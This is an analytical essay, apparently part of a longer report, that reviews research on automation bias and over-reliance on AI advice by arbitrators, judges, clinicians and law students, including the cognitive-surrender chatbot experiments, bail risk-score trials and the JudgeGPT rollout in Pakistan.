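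The AI Arbitrator is fairly defensible on any of these views, because the parties consent in writing to an AI system's "preliminary decision" and a human finalizes it. But they also consent to a human reviewing that decision and revising it as needed. If an arbitrator signed the draft unread, the parties would not get the process they agreed to, even by Ast's permissive standard. They would again have difficulty proving that the arbitrator had not read it.

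### Who looks for the errors

Counsel who rely on wrong AI output face opponents with a strong incentive to expose the error, since an invented citation embarrasses the side that filed it and weakens its case. American courts have also begun to punish such errors severely. Mayer Brown describes several decisions from the first four months of 2026. A federal appeals court fined both lawyers in a case with at least two dozen invented citations. Another federal court sanctioned all five lawyers of record over two briefs with at least eleven errors, and a third sanctioned a partner who had never read the brief his associate prepared with an AI tool. The Alabama Supreme Court dismissed an appeal because the invented authorities left it with "nothing to review".

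In England, Mayer Brown counts about 50 court cases so far that have dealt with AI hallucinations. Such counts leave out false citations that nobody noticed or that counsel quietly withdrew, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings had no false citations. They also provide very little information about the quality of legal reasoning, since a brief that cites ten real cases but misstates the law in all of them would not be counted.

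English arbitration law gives counsel a further reason to check the other side's work. A party loses the right to challenge an award over an irregularity that it could have discovered with reasonable diligence during the proceedings. False citations are easy to find, so Mayer Brown warns that a party that misses its opponent's may have no remedy afterwards. This bar does not apply when the tribunal itself introduces the false authority in its award, but the losing party must still show substantial injustice, meaning that the tribunal might well have decided differently without it.

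No one is in a comparable position to catch an arbitrator's errors. By the time the parties read the award, the case is over. The winner has no wish to fault it, and the loser can challenge it only on narrow grounds. *ARIHQ* does give losing parties a new reason to look up every case in an award, and practitioners already see AI contributing to a rise in award challenges, according to Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026). An arbitrator who wants to protect an award will therefore check its citations, but a bad argument she adopted from a draft puts the award at much less risk.

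The sanctions also all punish lawyers for accepting AI output that is wrong. No court fines a lawyer for ignoring a correct argument that an AI system suggested, and an opponent who benefits from the omission will not mention it. An arbitrator who replaces a correct draft ruling with a wrong one harms the losing party as much as one who signs a wrong draft. Under the Association's procedure, the losing party would never find out, because it does not see the draft.

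## Why people accept wrong advice from automated aids

An arbitrator who signs a wrong draft award often has the evidence against it in the file. In the hypothetical construction dispute, the ruling misreads the project manager's email, which the arbitrator could open in a click or two. Psychologists have studied such failures since the 1990s, mostly with pilots, plant operators and doctors. They can explain fairly well why people accept wrong advice even when they have the authority and information to reject it. They have also found many cases of people rejecting correct advice.

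### From advice to error

The error usually develops in stages. The advice often arrives before the arbitrator has formed her own view. She then pays less attention to the raw information because the draft appears to have dealt with it. She stops checking early, or skims the email without asking whether it contradicts the draft. Finally, she adopts the ruling. No single step is foolish, since the tool would be useless if she had to redo all its work.

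The ethics paper *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two forms of the bias. In weak automation bias, which the paper associates with negligence, a user follows the system without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the user knows about that evidence and follows the system anyway. For example, an arbitrator shows the weak form if she adopts a system's proposed ruling without opening an email that contradicts it. A log of the documents she opened could reveal this. It could not reveal the strong form, in which she reads and understands the email but still adopts a ruling she has no reason to prefer.

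An AI-generated draft can also mislead by omission. If the draft never raises waiver, for example, the arbitrator has no advice to check and may assume that waiver is not an issue. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 paper on medical AI, says that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

### The attentional account

Until 2010, researchers mostly treated automation bias and complacency as separate problems. Complacency meant that people monitoring an automated process missed its failures, while automation bias concerned aids that recommend decisions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and argued that they overlap and that attention is central to each.

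Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. An operator who has to steer by hand while watching a reliable automatic system will look mostly at the steering. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, the operator's attitudes, her workload and the system's record together make her tend to watch the system less. This leads to an error only if the system fails while her attention is elsewhere. She becomes more watchful after noticing a failure and less watchful after a long run of correct output.

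The more accurate a system is, the less likely its user is to catch the errors that remain. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions, raises this as an objection to building more accurate systems as a remedy. Greater accuracy can still reduce the number of errors that get through. Suppose a judge uses a drafting tool that is wrong on 20% of issues, and she catches half of those errors, so 10% of her rulings are wrong. With a better tool that is wrong on only 5% of issues, she checks less carefully and catches one error in ten. Now 4.5% of her rulings are wrong, less than half as many as before, although each of the tool's errors is much more likely to get past her.

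People can look at evidence without paying attention to it. In some of the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, participants called up all the information they needed to see that the aid was wrong and still followed it. The prescribing study calls this looking but not seeing, or inattentional blindness. A person who expects the evidence to confirm the advice may process it too shallowly to notice that it doesn't. An arbitrator could therefore spend a minute reading the email, miss the error in the draft, and honestly report that she had checked the draft against the record.

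### Pilots and instructions to check

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues did the early work on automation bias in aviation. In an experiment they published in 1998, professional pilots flew a simulator in which an automated system falsely reported an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed.

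In Skitka and Mosier's 1999 experiment, two groups of students monitored gauges during a simulated flight, and one group also had a computer that watched the gauges and recommended actions. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the computer could be wrong. When the computer failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working alone. Students with the computer also followed recommendations that the gauges contradicted.

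The pilots' experience gave them little protection, probably because most of it was with automation that worked. A pilot with thousands of hours in a modern cockpit knows a lot about engine fires, but she has also learned that warnings are nearly always right. Her expertise helps only if she looks at the other instruments and thinks about what they show. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

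Instructions to check failed for similar reasons. The students already knew that the system could be wrong, and the instructions didn't identify when it was. A busy person can't verify everything and may miss an error even when checking. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that adding a second crew member reduced neither errors of commission nor errors of omission. Training people specifically about automation bias reduced only errors of commission. A recommendation gives people something to verify, but nothing prompts them to check for an event that the computer has missed.

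*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that people who check more make fewer errors of commission. It also lists exposure to system failures, training about the bias and prompts to verify among the interventions that have had little success. Checking helps when people do it properly, but they often don't do so just because they are told to. Procedures that force people to act before seeing the advice may work better.

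The computer's advice was also easier to check in the aviation tasks than it is in legal work. Students who looked at a gauge could be certain that the computer was wrong. The project manager's email is open to interpretation, and an arbitrator who reads it with the draft's reading in mind may find that reading natural.

### How much harm wrong advice does

The most frequently cited estimate comes from a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, which covered 74 studies in health care, aviation and other fields. According to a summary by the Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2026), its meta-analysis found that wrong advice from clinical decision support, software that advises doctors on diagnosis or treatment, raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The increase is relative, so if doctors without the software got 30% of cases wrong, wrong advice would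 raise that to about 38%. According to *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, from the patient-safety magazine PSQH, the review also found that clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases. That range describes people who had already reached an answer and is weak evidence about those who read the advice first.

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care. They found automation bias even when people had only one task, which challenged the view that it arises only during multitasking. In these single-task cases, people typically had to diagnose a problem and the aid's answer was hard to verify. Lyell and Coiera attribute this to cognitive load, the demand a task makes on attention and working memory. If checking an answer takes as much mental work as solving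 the problem, people are more likely to skip the check or do it badly.

This is a problem for legal work, where checking the reasoning can take a lot of effort even when the reviewer has nothing else to do. An arbitrator with only one award to review still has to read the contract, the correspondence and the cases to verify its reasoning on waiver.

The evidence on load is mixed, however. In the prescribing experiment, neither harder tasks nor interruptions affected the number of automation-bias errors. An experiment can make a task harder without making the aid's advice much harder to check. Lyell and Coiera's conclusion also rests on comparisons between studies with different tasks, aids and participants, so something other than the effort of verification could explain part of the pattern.

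*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments from 2015 to 2025. They had 19,774 participants, of whom 9,000 took part in a single study of aircraft identification. Eleven of the experiments were in health care, where samples were often small. Trust and task complexity again emerged as the main causes of automation bias. Professional experience and knowledge of the subject gave the most protection, which seems to contradict the aviation research.

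In the best-known of these studies, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience therefore reduced the fall from about 60 percentage points to 37, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Romeo and Conti point out that experience reduced only errors of commission, while errors of omission were similar in all groups.

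These drops overstate the harm from wrong advice because they are measured against results with correct advice rather than results with no advice. Correct advice probably raised the higher figures.

Romeo and Conti also discuss three studies that found no automation bias. Police officers, mental-health practitioners and people deciding on teachers' contracts tended to accept advice that matched what they already thought and resist advice that did not, which the studies attribute to confirmation bias. This explanation does not apply to an arbitrator who reads the draft before she has thought about waiver, because she has not yet formed an opinion.

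### The cognitive surrender experiments

Most of this research used aids that issue an alarm, a score or a category. AI systems that write fluent reasons might be more persuasive. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomized study in which physicians deferred to a language model's wrong diagnostic advice. The most detailed evidence on chatbots comes from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), which uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself.

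The study included three main experiments and a small online replication, with 1,372 participants in total. Each participant answered seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants with access to AI could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, at random, with a short, confident explanation.

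In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. The second group used it on just over half the problems. When they consulted it, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, and it did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

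| Experiment and group | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The accuracy figures include problems on which participants never opened the chatbot. If having it available did not affect accuracy on those problems, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the problems where participants did consult it. Across all problems, the error rate rose from 54.2% to 68.5%, a relative increase of 26%. Goddard and colleagues' meta-analysis has the same figure, but the tasks differ so much that the match is probably a coincidence.

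When people consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they gave the same answer in 73.2% of cases, which Shaw and Nave classify as surrender. But the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves, and more than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong. Some participants therefore probably agreed with the chatbot because they had made the same mistake. The experiment did not collect a first answer from each participant, so these people cannot be distinguished from those who gave up a correct view or never formed one. Better evidence that the advice did harm is that participants who received it were less accurate than people working alone.

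In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. Accuracy without AI fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. People followed wrong answers about as often with the time limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), but the limit left them less able to replace a wrong answer with a right one. In the pooled data, people under time pressure corrected the chatbot in only 6.2% of the cases where they had consulted it and it was wrong. In another 13.8%, they rejected its answer but still got the problem wrong. An arbitrator five days from her deadline may likewise sense that a draft is wrong but not have time to work out the right ruling.

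The third experiment had 450 participants. Some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every problem whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become more discerning rather than more suspicious. Because they received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Arbitrators seldom get comparable feedback.

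Incentives and feedback helped people without AI even more. Participants in the control group averaged 49.6% with the chatbot available and 42.4% without it. Those given incentives and feedback averaged 63.3% and 64.2%, so an assistant that was wrong half the time no longer gave a measurable benefit. The figures without AI are fairly imprecise because they come from a single problem per person.

Shaw and Nave acknowledge that puzzles in a controlled setting may not represent everyday decisions. The participants also had no professional duty to check. But each problem took little time to verify and contained everything needed to solve it, which is rarely true of a draft award.

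### When people reject right advice

People also reject automated advice that is better than their own judgment. This is usually called algorithm aversion, a term from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. They had people forecast outcomes such as students' success on a business course, and let some of them watch a statistical model make its forecasts. Those who had seen the model err were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgment, particularly in structured tasks, as Shaw and Nave note.

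How much people rely on a system depends partly on whether they have seen it fail. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while people who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. For lawyers, the most visible failure is an invented case. A lawyer who has been embarrassed by one may stop using a tool that analyzes notice clauses very well. A lawyer whose tool never invents cases may not notice that it misreads real ones.

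Whether people have already committed to an answer also matters. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, participants answered first and often kept their own answer even when the advice was right. Shaw and Nave's participants, who recorded no first answer and chose to ask for help, followed most of the advice they got. Romeo and Conti report a similar effect in medical diagnosis. Doctors who judged a case first tended to stick to their view if the AI disagreed, and to become complacent about later advice if it agreed. Seeing the advice first improved doctors' accuracy overall but misled them more when the advice was wrong, an effect that also appears in simulated trials.

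How much people know about AI seems to affect how much they rely on it. In Horowitz and Kahn's 9,000-participant study of aircraft identification, people who knew very little about AI tended to reject its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with the most knowledge came closest to appropriate reliance. If lawyers are similar, a short introductory course could turn under-reliance into over-reliance.

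People who accept less wrong advice do not necessarily reject more right advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a 2025 study of ear-infection diagnosis, measured both errors on indices where a value above 1 indicates a problem. Medical students scored 1.4 for automation bias and 1.1 for harmful aversion, which means keeping a wrong diagnosis despite right advice. Doctors with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9 and 0.68, so they were better at recognizing which advice to take, rather than simply more sceptical.

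People's stated aversion to AI advice is a poor predictor of whether they will rely on it. In a study by Gaube and colleagues that Romeo and Conti discuss, radiologists rated advice labelled as AI lower in quality than advice labelled as human, and relied on it anyway.

### Anchoring, deference and blame

People sometimes follow wrong advice because of anchoring rather than automation bias. Anchoring is the pull of an initial figure or opinion on a later judgment. Suppose an AI-generated draft award puts the contractor's damages at $900,000. The arbitrator works through every invoice and arrives at $850,000, but without the draft she would have arrived at $700,000. She still searched for and weighed the evidence herself, so this is anchoring and not automation bias. A human colleague's draft could have had the same effect.

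Changing the label on advice can help distinguish anchoring from deference to AI. In a financial trust game with 319 participants, also described by Romeo and Conti, Klingbeil and colleagues found that people relied more on advice labelled as AI than on advice labelled as coming from a human expert, even when it contradicted information in front of them. Anchoring alone would not produce that difference.

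An arbitrator can rationally defer to a better adviser when she cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. She will accept some wrong answers as a result, but the policy is still sensible. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender may be optimal where the system is statistically superior. The policy should change, though, when the system's record worsens or checking its answers becomes easy.

By that test, their third experiment suggests that participants' deference was partly reasonable and partly not. Participants had good reason to expect a well-known chatbot to solve simple puzzles, and feedback made them about twice as likely to reject its mistakes. But they still followed most of its wrong answers, even though many could have solved the problems alone. Each participant had only six AI-assisted problems in which to learn how unreliable the chatbot was, so some of the remaining deference may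 also have been reasonable.

A person may also follow a system because a mistake will be easier to excuse if the machine recommended it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* suggests that clinicians who stop looking for evidence may be transferring responsibility to the machine. Unlike someone who is not paying attention, a person who wants an excuse may know that the advice is doubtful. If this motive were common, reminding people of their responsibility should make them check more.

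The evidence that people accept wrong advice because they feel less responsible for the outcome is weak. Kupfer and colleagues had 93 people select job candidates with an AI dashboard. Romeo and Conti report that warning participants that the system could err made them check more thoroughly, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. In a 1998 cockpit experiment, making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance either. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

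Arbitrators have less to gain from blaming a machine than these participants did. An arbitrator who keeps her use of AI secret cannot use it as an excuse, and one who admits it risks having the award annulled. Michel Jeanniot said he had relied in good faith on his legal research tool after the Quebec court had already annulled his award, so his statement is weak evidence that he was thinking about blame when he accepted the citations.

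## Experiments with judges, law students and simulated cases

Fewer experiments have studied legal tasks than flying or medical diagnosis. Most of the legal experiments measured how often people agreed with an AI system or how good their finished work was. Only a few recorded what people did when the advice was wrong, and the clearest of these used lay people and simple cases. The largest trial with working judges did not record when the AI system was wrong.

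### Simulated defendants and wrong advice

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants accused of homicide, threats and trespassing. For each case, participants read seven witness statements that all pointed to guilt or all to innocence, though two did so less clearly. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third, and nobody told the participants its error rate.

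One group saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave a personal judgment with the rating hidden. The other group gave a personal judgment first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it. Participants could answer high, medium or low.

On the third case, where the advice was a wrong rating, 66.2% of the people who judged first were right before they saw the advice, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. Once the first group saw the advice, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2% at the same step.

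| With the wrong rating on screen | Right answer | "Medium" | Accepted the AI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI first (76 people) | 26 (34%) | 35 (46%) | 15 (20%) |
| Judged first (74 people) | 32 (43%) | 32 (43%) | 10 (14%) |

The "medium" column was calculated by subtracting the published counts from the totals. It shows why Agudo and colleagues could report both that few people complied with the wrong advice (25 of 150) and that the advice made judgments much less accurate. Many participants chose "medium", which matched neither the advice nor the witnesses' evidence. In the group that judged first, 49 people were right before the advice and 32 afterwards, so relative self-reliance was at most 32/49, or 0.65. Similarly, an arbitrator who reads a draft that wrongly rejects the contractor's whole claim might feel unsure and award half, and a log of accepted and rejected drafts would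 record that as independent judgment.

In a second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries rated the probability of guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. All the statements were unambiguous, and the AI was wrong about three defendants. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had not yet seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18.1 on average, compared with 28.2 among those who had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. Wrong advice therefore shifted the average by about ten points, far too little to reverse the average verdict. Between 21% and 24% of each group accepted at least one of the three wrong ratings.

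The benefit of correct advice was less consistent. In the first experiment, 63.2% of people who saw the AI's advice first got both of the other cases right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged alone. In the second, correct advice made no significant difference.

The participants were nearly all lay people, and the AI gave no reasons. The cases were also easy, because Agudo and colleagues wanted to know whether people would follow errors they could have spotted unaided. A real case file contains evidence on both sides, which would probably make a wrong rating harder to dismiss.

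The experiment imitated RisCanvi, a system that rates the risk of reoffending among prisoners in Catalonia. Officials there reportedly disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures do not establish severe over-reliance, because the 18% covers only the high-risk ratings and so does not show how many of all the ratings officials should have changed.

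### Parole decisions with fairness explanations

A study of parole decisions also used simulated advice, but it reported agreement with right and wrong recommendations together. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, recruited 48 lay people in the United States, who read short profiles based on criminal records from a Florida county and decided whether to grant parole. Each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The order of the conditions varied. The recommendations were designed to be right exactly half the time, judged by whether the person in the original record had reoffended.

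Participants agreed with the AI on 58.9% of decisions without the charts and 56.6% with them, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.305). Daish and colleagues treat this comparison as a test of automation bias, but a lower agreement rate could mean that people accepted wrong advice less often, correct advice less often, or both.

The published averages are enough to separate the two. A decision is accurate if the participant accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. Since half the advice was right and there were only two possible answers,

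acceptance of right advice = accuracy + agreement − 50%

acceptance of wrong advice = agreement − accuracy + 50%.

| Condition | Accuracy | Agreement with AI | Agreed with right advice | Agreed with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with advice they did not see | 60.2% | 50.0% | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| AI recommendation | 59.4% | 58.9% | 68.2% | 49.5% |
| AI recommendation and fairness chart | 59.8% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 46.8% |

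The recommendations increased agreement with the AI by about 8 percentage points when it was right and 10 when it was wrong. Participants gave the advice some weight but showed no sign of being able to tell when it was right. The charts slightly reduced acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice. These are estimates from group averages, and differences this small may be due to chance.

The title's claim about fairness is also doubtful. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates fell from 26.6 points when participants worked alone to 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the charts. But a gap calculated from 8 decisions tends to be larger by chance than one calculated from 32. Someone with no bias who is right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions. Daish and colleagues say a simulation they ran beforehand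 found no significant problem with the unequal numbers of decisions, but the pattern is close to what chance would produce.

### Bail recommendations in real courts

Trials in American courts have tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score an arrested person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge chooses between cash bail and release on a signature, with no deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 first arrests there. They calculated a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in a randomly chosen subset.

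The judge went against just over 30% of the recommendations, usually by making a more lenient decision. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway.

It is harder to establish whether the recommendations improved the decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if the judge releases someone who then offends, or imposes bail on someone who would not have offended if released without it. Researchers cannot observe the second kind of error directly, because they never see what that person would have done without bail.

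Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose two comparable groups of 100 people each include the same unknown number who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge either releases each of these people or imposes bail needlessly. If the judge releases 50 of them without the recommendation and 53 with it, three fewer people received needless bail, whatever the unknown number is. The researchers can therefore measure the change in total errors without knowing the total.

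In the trial, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the overall error rate was unchanged. Following every recommendation would have led to worse decisions, mainly by imposing more needless bail, so the judge was right to reject at least some of them. But the trial did not measure how the judge responded to wrong advice. The overall error rate would look the same if the recommendations had corrected some decisions and spoiled an equal number. The results also come from interim data in one county.

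In a larger trial in four Utah counties, judges disagreed with the formula far more often, and in the opposite direction. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes 9,855 cases that judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. Judges imposed cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases when they could not see the recommendation and in 46.1% when they could. They decided against about 80% of release recommendations when they could not see them and 72% when they could. Seeing the recommendation reduced total disagreement, in both directions, from about 58% to 52% of cases, a shift very similar to the one in Wisconsin.

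Rejecting 72% of release recommendations could be serious under-reliance. Among people on whom judges imposed bail without seeing the formula's recommendation to release them, 14.0% were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8% of those whom both the judge and the formula would release. Most of the first group were not arrested again, but some may have avoided arrest because they were in jail. Imai and colleagues warn that one cannot tell from these raw rates which decisions were correct.

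### The wider record on risk scores

The wider literature also suggests that risk scores have little influence on judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on bail, sentencing and parole, most of it American. In one laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The advice probably had less influence because participants had already committed to a prediction and knew that the algorithm was right 68% of the time. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after courts adopted such tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

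Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far does not suggest over-reliance. They cite frequent overrides and research in Virginia in which the recommendations' influence declined over time. These findings are good evidence that judges do not routinely rubber-stamp risk scores, but weaker evidence that judges override the mistaken recommendations, because few of the studies could identify which ones were wrong. For example, a judge who overrides 40% of recommendations at random will still follow about 60% of the bad ones.

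In a study of 62 judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, some judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, and others did worse. The better judges knew things the algorithm had missed, and their attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances helped them identify risky defendants. The others added noise and were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

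These findings apply only loosely to AI systems that write legal analysis. The tools in the review predict an event, mostly with simple statistical formulas. A judge who receives a risk score of four out of six still has to reach a decision and find reasons for it, whereas a draft award contains both. The reasons might help a reader find a mistake or persuade her that there isn't one.

### Law students with generative AI

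Trials of generative AI in legal work have mostly used law students and measured the quality and speed of their output. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 students complete six legal tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analyzing a complaint. The students worked without AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources before it answers.

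Both tools improved the overall quality of the students' work and made them more productive on most tasks. The reasoning model deepened their analysis but also led them to submit more invented material. Students with the legal tool submitted about as much invented material as those without AI.

The invented material in the memos shows that students over-relied on the system by adopting false output, but it does not show what share of the false output they missed. If ten false statements remain in the finished memos, the students may have missed ten out of twelve or ten out of a hundred. Researchers would need to compare the system's answers with the memos to find out. They would also have to look for misread cases and weak arguments, which are harder to count than invented authorities like those in *ARIHQ*.

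A 2026 trial by Nicholas Bednar and colleagues, with about 100 law students, comes closer to measuring reliance, because the students had drafts to revise. Revising with AI helped weak memos and harmed some strong ones. Students could have produced this pattern by accepting most suggestions whatever their quality, since a weak draft has more room to improve and a strong one has more to lose. But imprecise marking can produce a similar pattern. A memo that got a high first mark partly by chance will tend to score lower the second time, even if the student changes nothing. A revised memo also combines dozens of accepted and rejected suggestions, so a change in its overall mark does not show how the student responded to the bad ones.

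AI can also help lawyers read. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (2024), Aileen Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI-generated highlighting, an AI-generated summary, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries made no difference to speed or quality, and adding them to the highlighting reduced its benefit.

The experiment compared forms of assistance but did not compare correct assistance with incorrect assistance. Highlighting should be easier to check than a summary because the full text stays in front of the reader, but it may also draw her attention away from whatever it misses. In the hypothetical construction dispute, an arbitrator could work faster and just as well on most files, then overlook the project manager's email in the one file where the system failed to highlight it.

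### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest experiment with judges took place in Pakistan's trial courts, which have fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and most of the country's 2.26 million pending cases. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, the system runs a keyword search of 129,235 judicial opinions and statutes, retrieves the ten most relevant passages, and writes an answer with footnotes that link to the passages it cites. Judges can check these citations quickly, but they can't tell from the answer whether the search missed a relevant case.

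The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, to three arms.

| Arm | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training | Extra logins | Extra prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT for judicial work | 56 | 212 |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | General course on technology and law | 10 | 25 |
| Control | 182 | No | The same general course | – | – |

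The first arm was much larger because the judicial academy wanted more judges to receive the tool and the training. Its course had six 90-minute evening lectures, with assignments in which judges practised research, drafting and checking sources. Mehmood and colleagues say that targeted training increased use fourfold over generic training, but the estimates in the table imply an even larger difference, especially in prompts.

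In the later survey, 55% of the control group described themselves as frequent users of generative AI, although only about 25% of judges had been familiar with large language models such as ChatGPT before the trial. Targeted training raised the share of frequent users by about 13 percentage points. The trial therefore compared JudgeGPT and its training with whatever other AI tools the control judges had found for themselves.

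Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts by the share of their judges who had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. At the median share, about 20%, a district resolved 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% above the average of roughly 29,200. Judges did not report longer hours or heavier workloads.

If the other judges' output did not change, each trained judge must have resolved about a third more cases. That is surprisingly large because, after 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had sent only slightly more than 200 prompts each, about five a week, while the average judge in the study decided 115 cases a month. The judges had also volunteered for the programme, so those in districts with many trained judges may have been more eager to clear their backlogs. The result did hold up under several checks.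 Districts with more trained judges had not followed a noticeably different trend beforehand, and no single region accounted for the gain.

Judges used the chatbot mainly for legal research and writing. In nearly 60% of prompts, they asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help expressing it. In another fifth, the judge asked the system to assess the right decision, produce the reasoning, or write an opinion or order with little guidance. Mehmood and colleagues call these prompts "substantive AI delegation". Targeted training shifted use towards summarizing and improving text and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify.

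### Why appeals and writing scores do not measure caught errors

Mehmood and colleagues used appeals as one check on quality. When the share of trained judges rose by 20 percentage points, appeals fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases, less than 1% of the average rate. They call this result only suggestive because it is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections. If the result is right, a large increase in obviously bad rulings is unlikely.

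The appeal rate does not measure how often judges caught wrong advice. Whether a party appeals depends on money, time and the chance of success, as well as on whether the ruling was right. A well-written but wrong judgment might persuade the losing party not to appeal. The extra resolved cases may also have been simpler ones that nobody would appeal, which would lower the appeal rate even if the quality of the other decisions did not change.

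Suppose JudgeGPT gives a wrong answer on a decisive point in 50 of every 1,000 cases. Careful judges adopt 5 of those answers and careless judges adopt 25. If each wrong ruling raises the chance of an appeal by ten percentage points, the careless judges will face only two more appeals per 1,000 cases, despite making five times as many errors because of the AI. A modest change in the mix of cases could hide a difference that small.

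The appeals in the data were also heard within the trial courts. Decisions by the higher courts, including reversals, may take several years to appear. Even after a reversal, researchers would have to check the chat log to establish whether the judge had followed wrong advice, ignored correct advice or made the mistake without AI advice.

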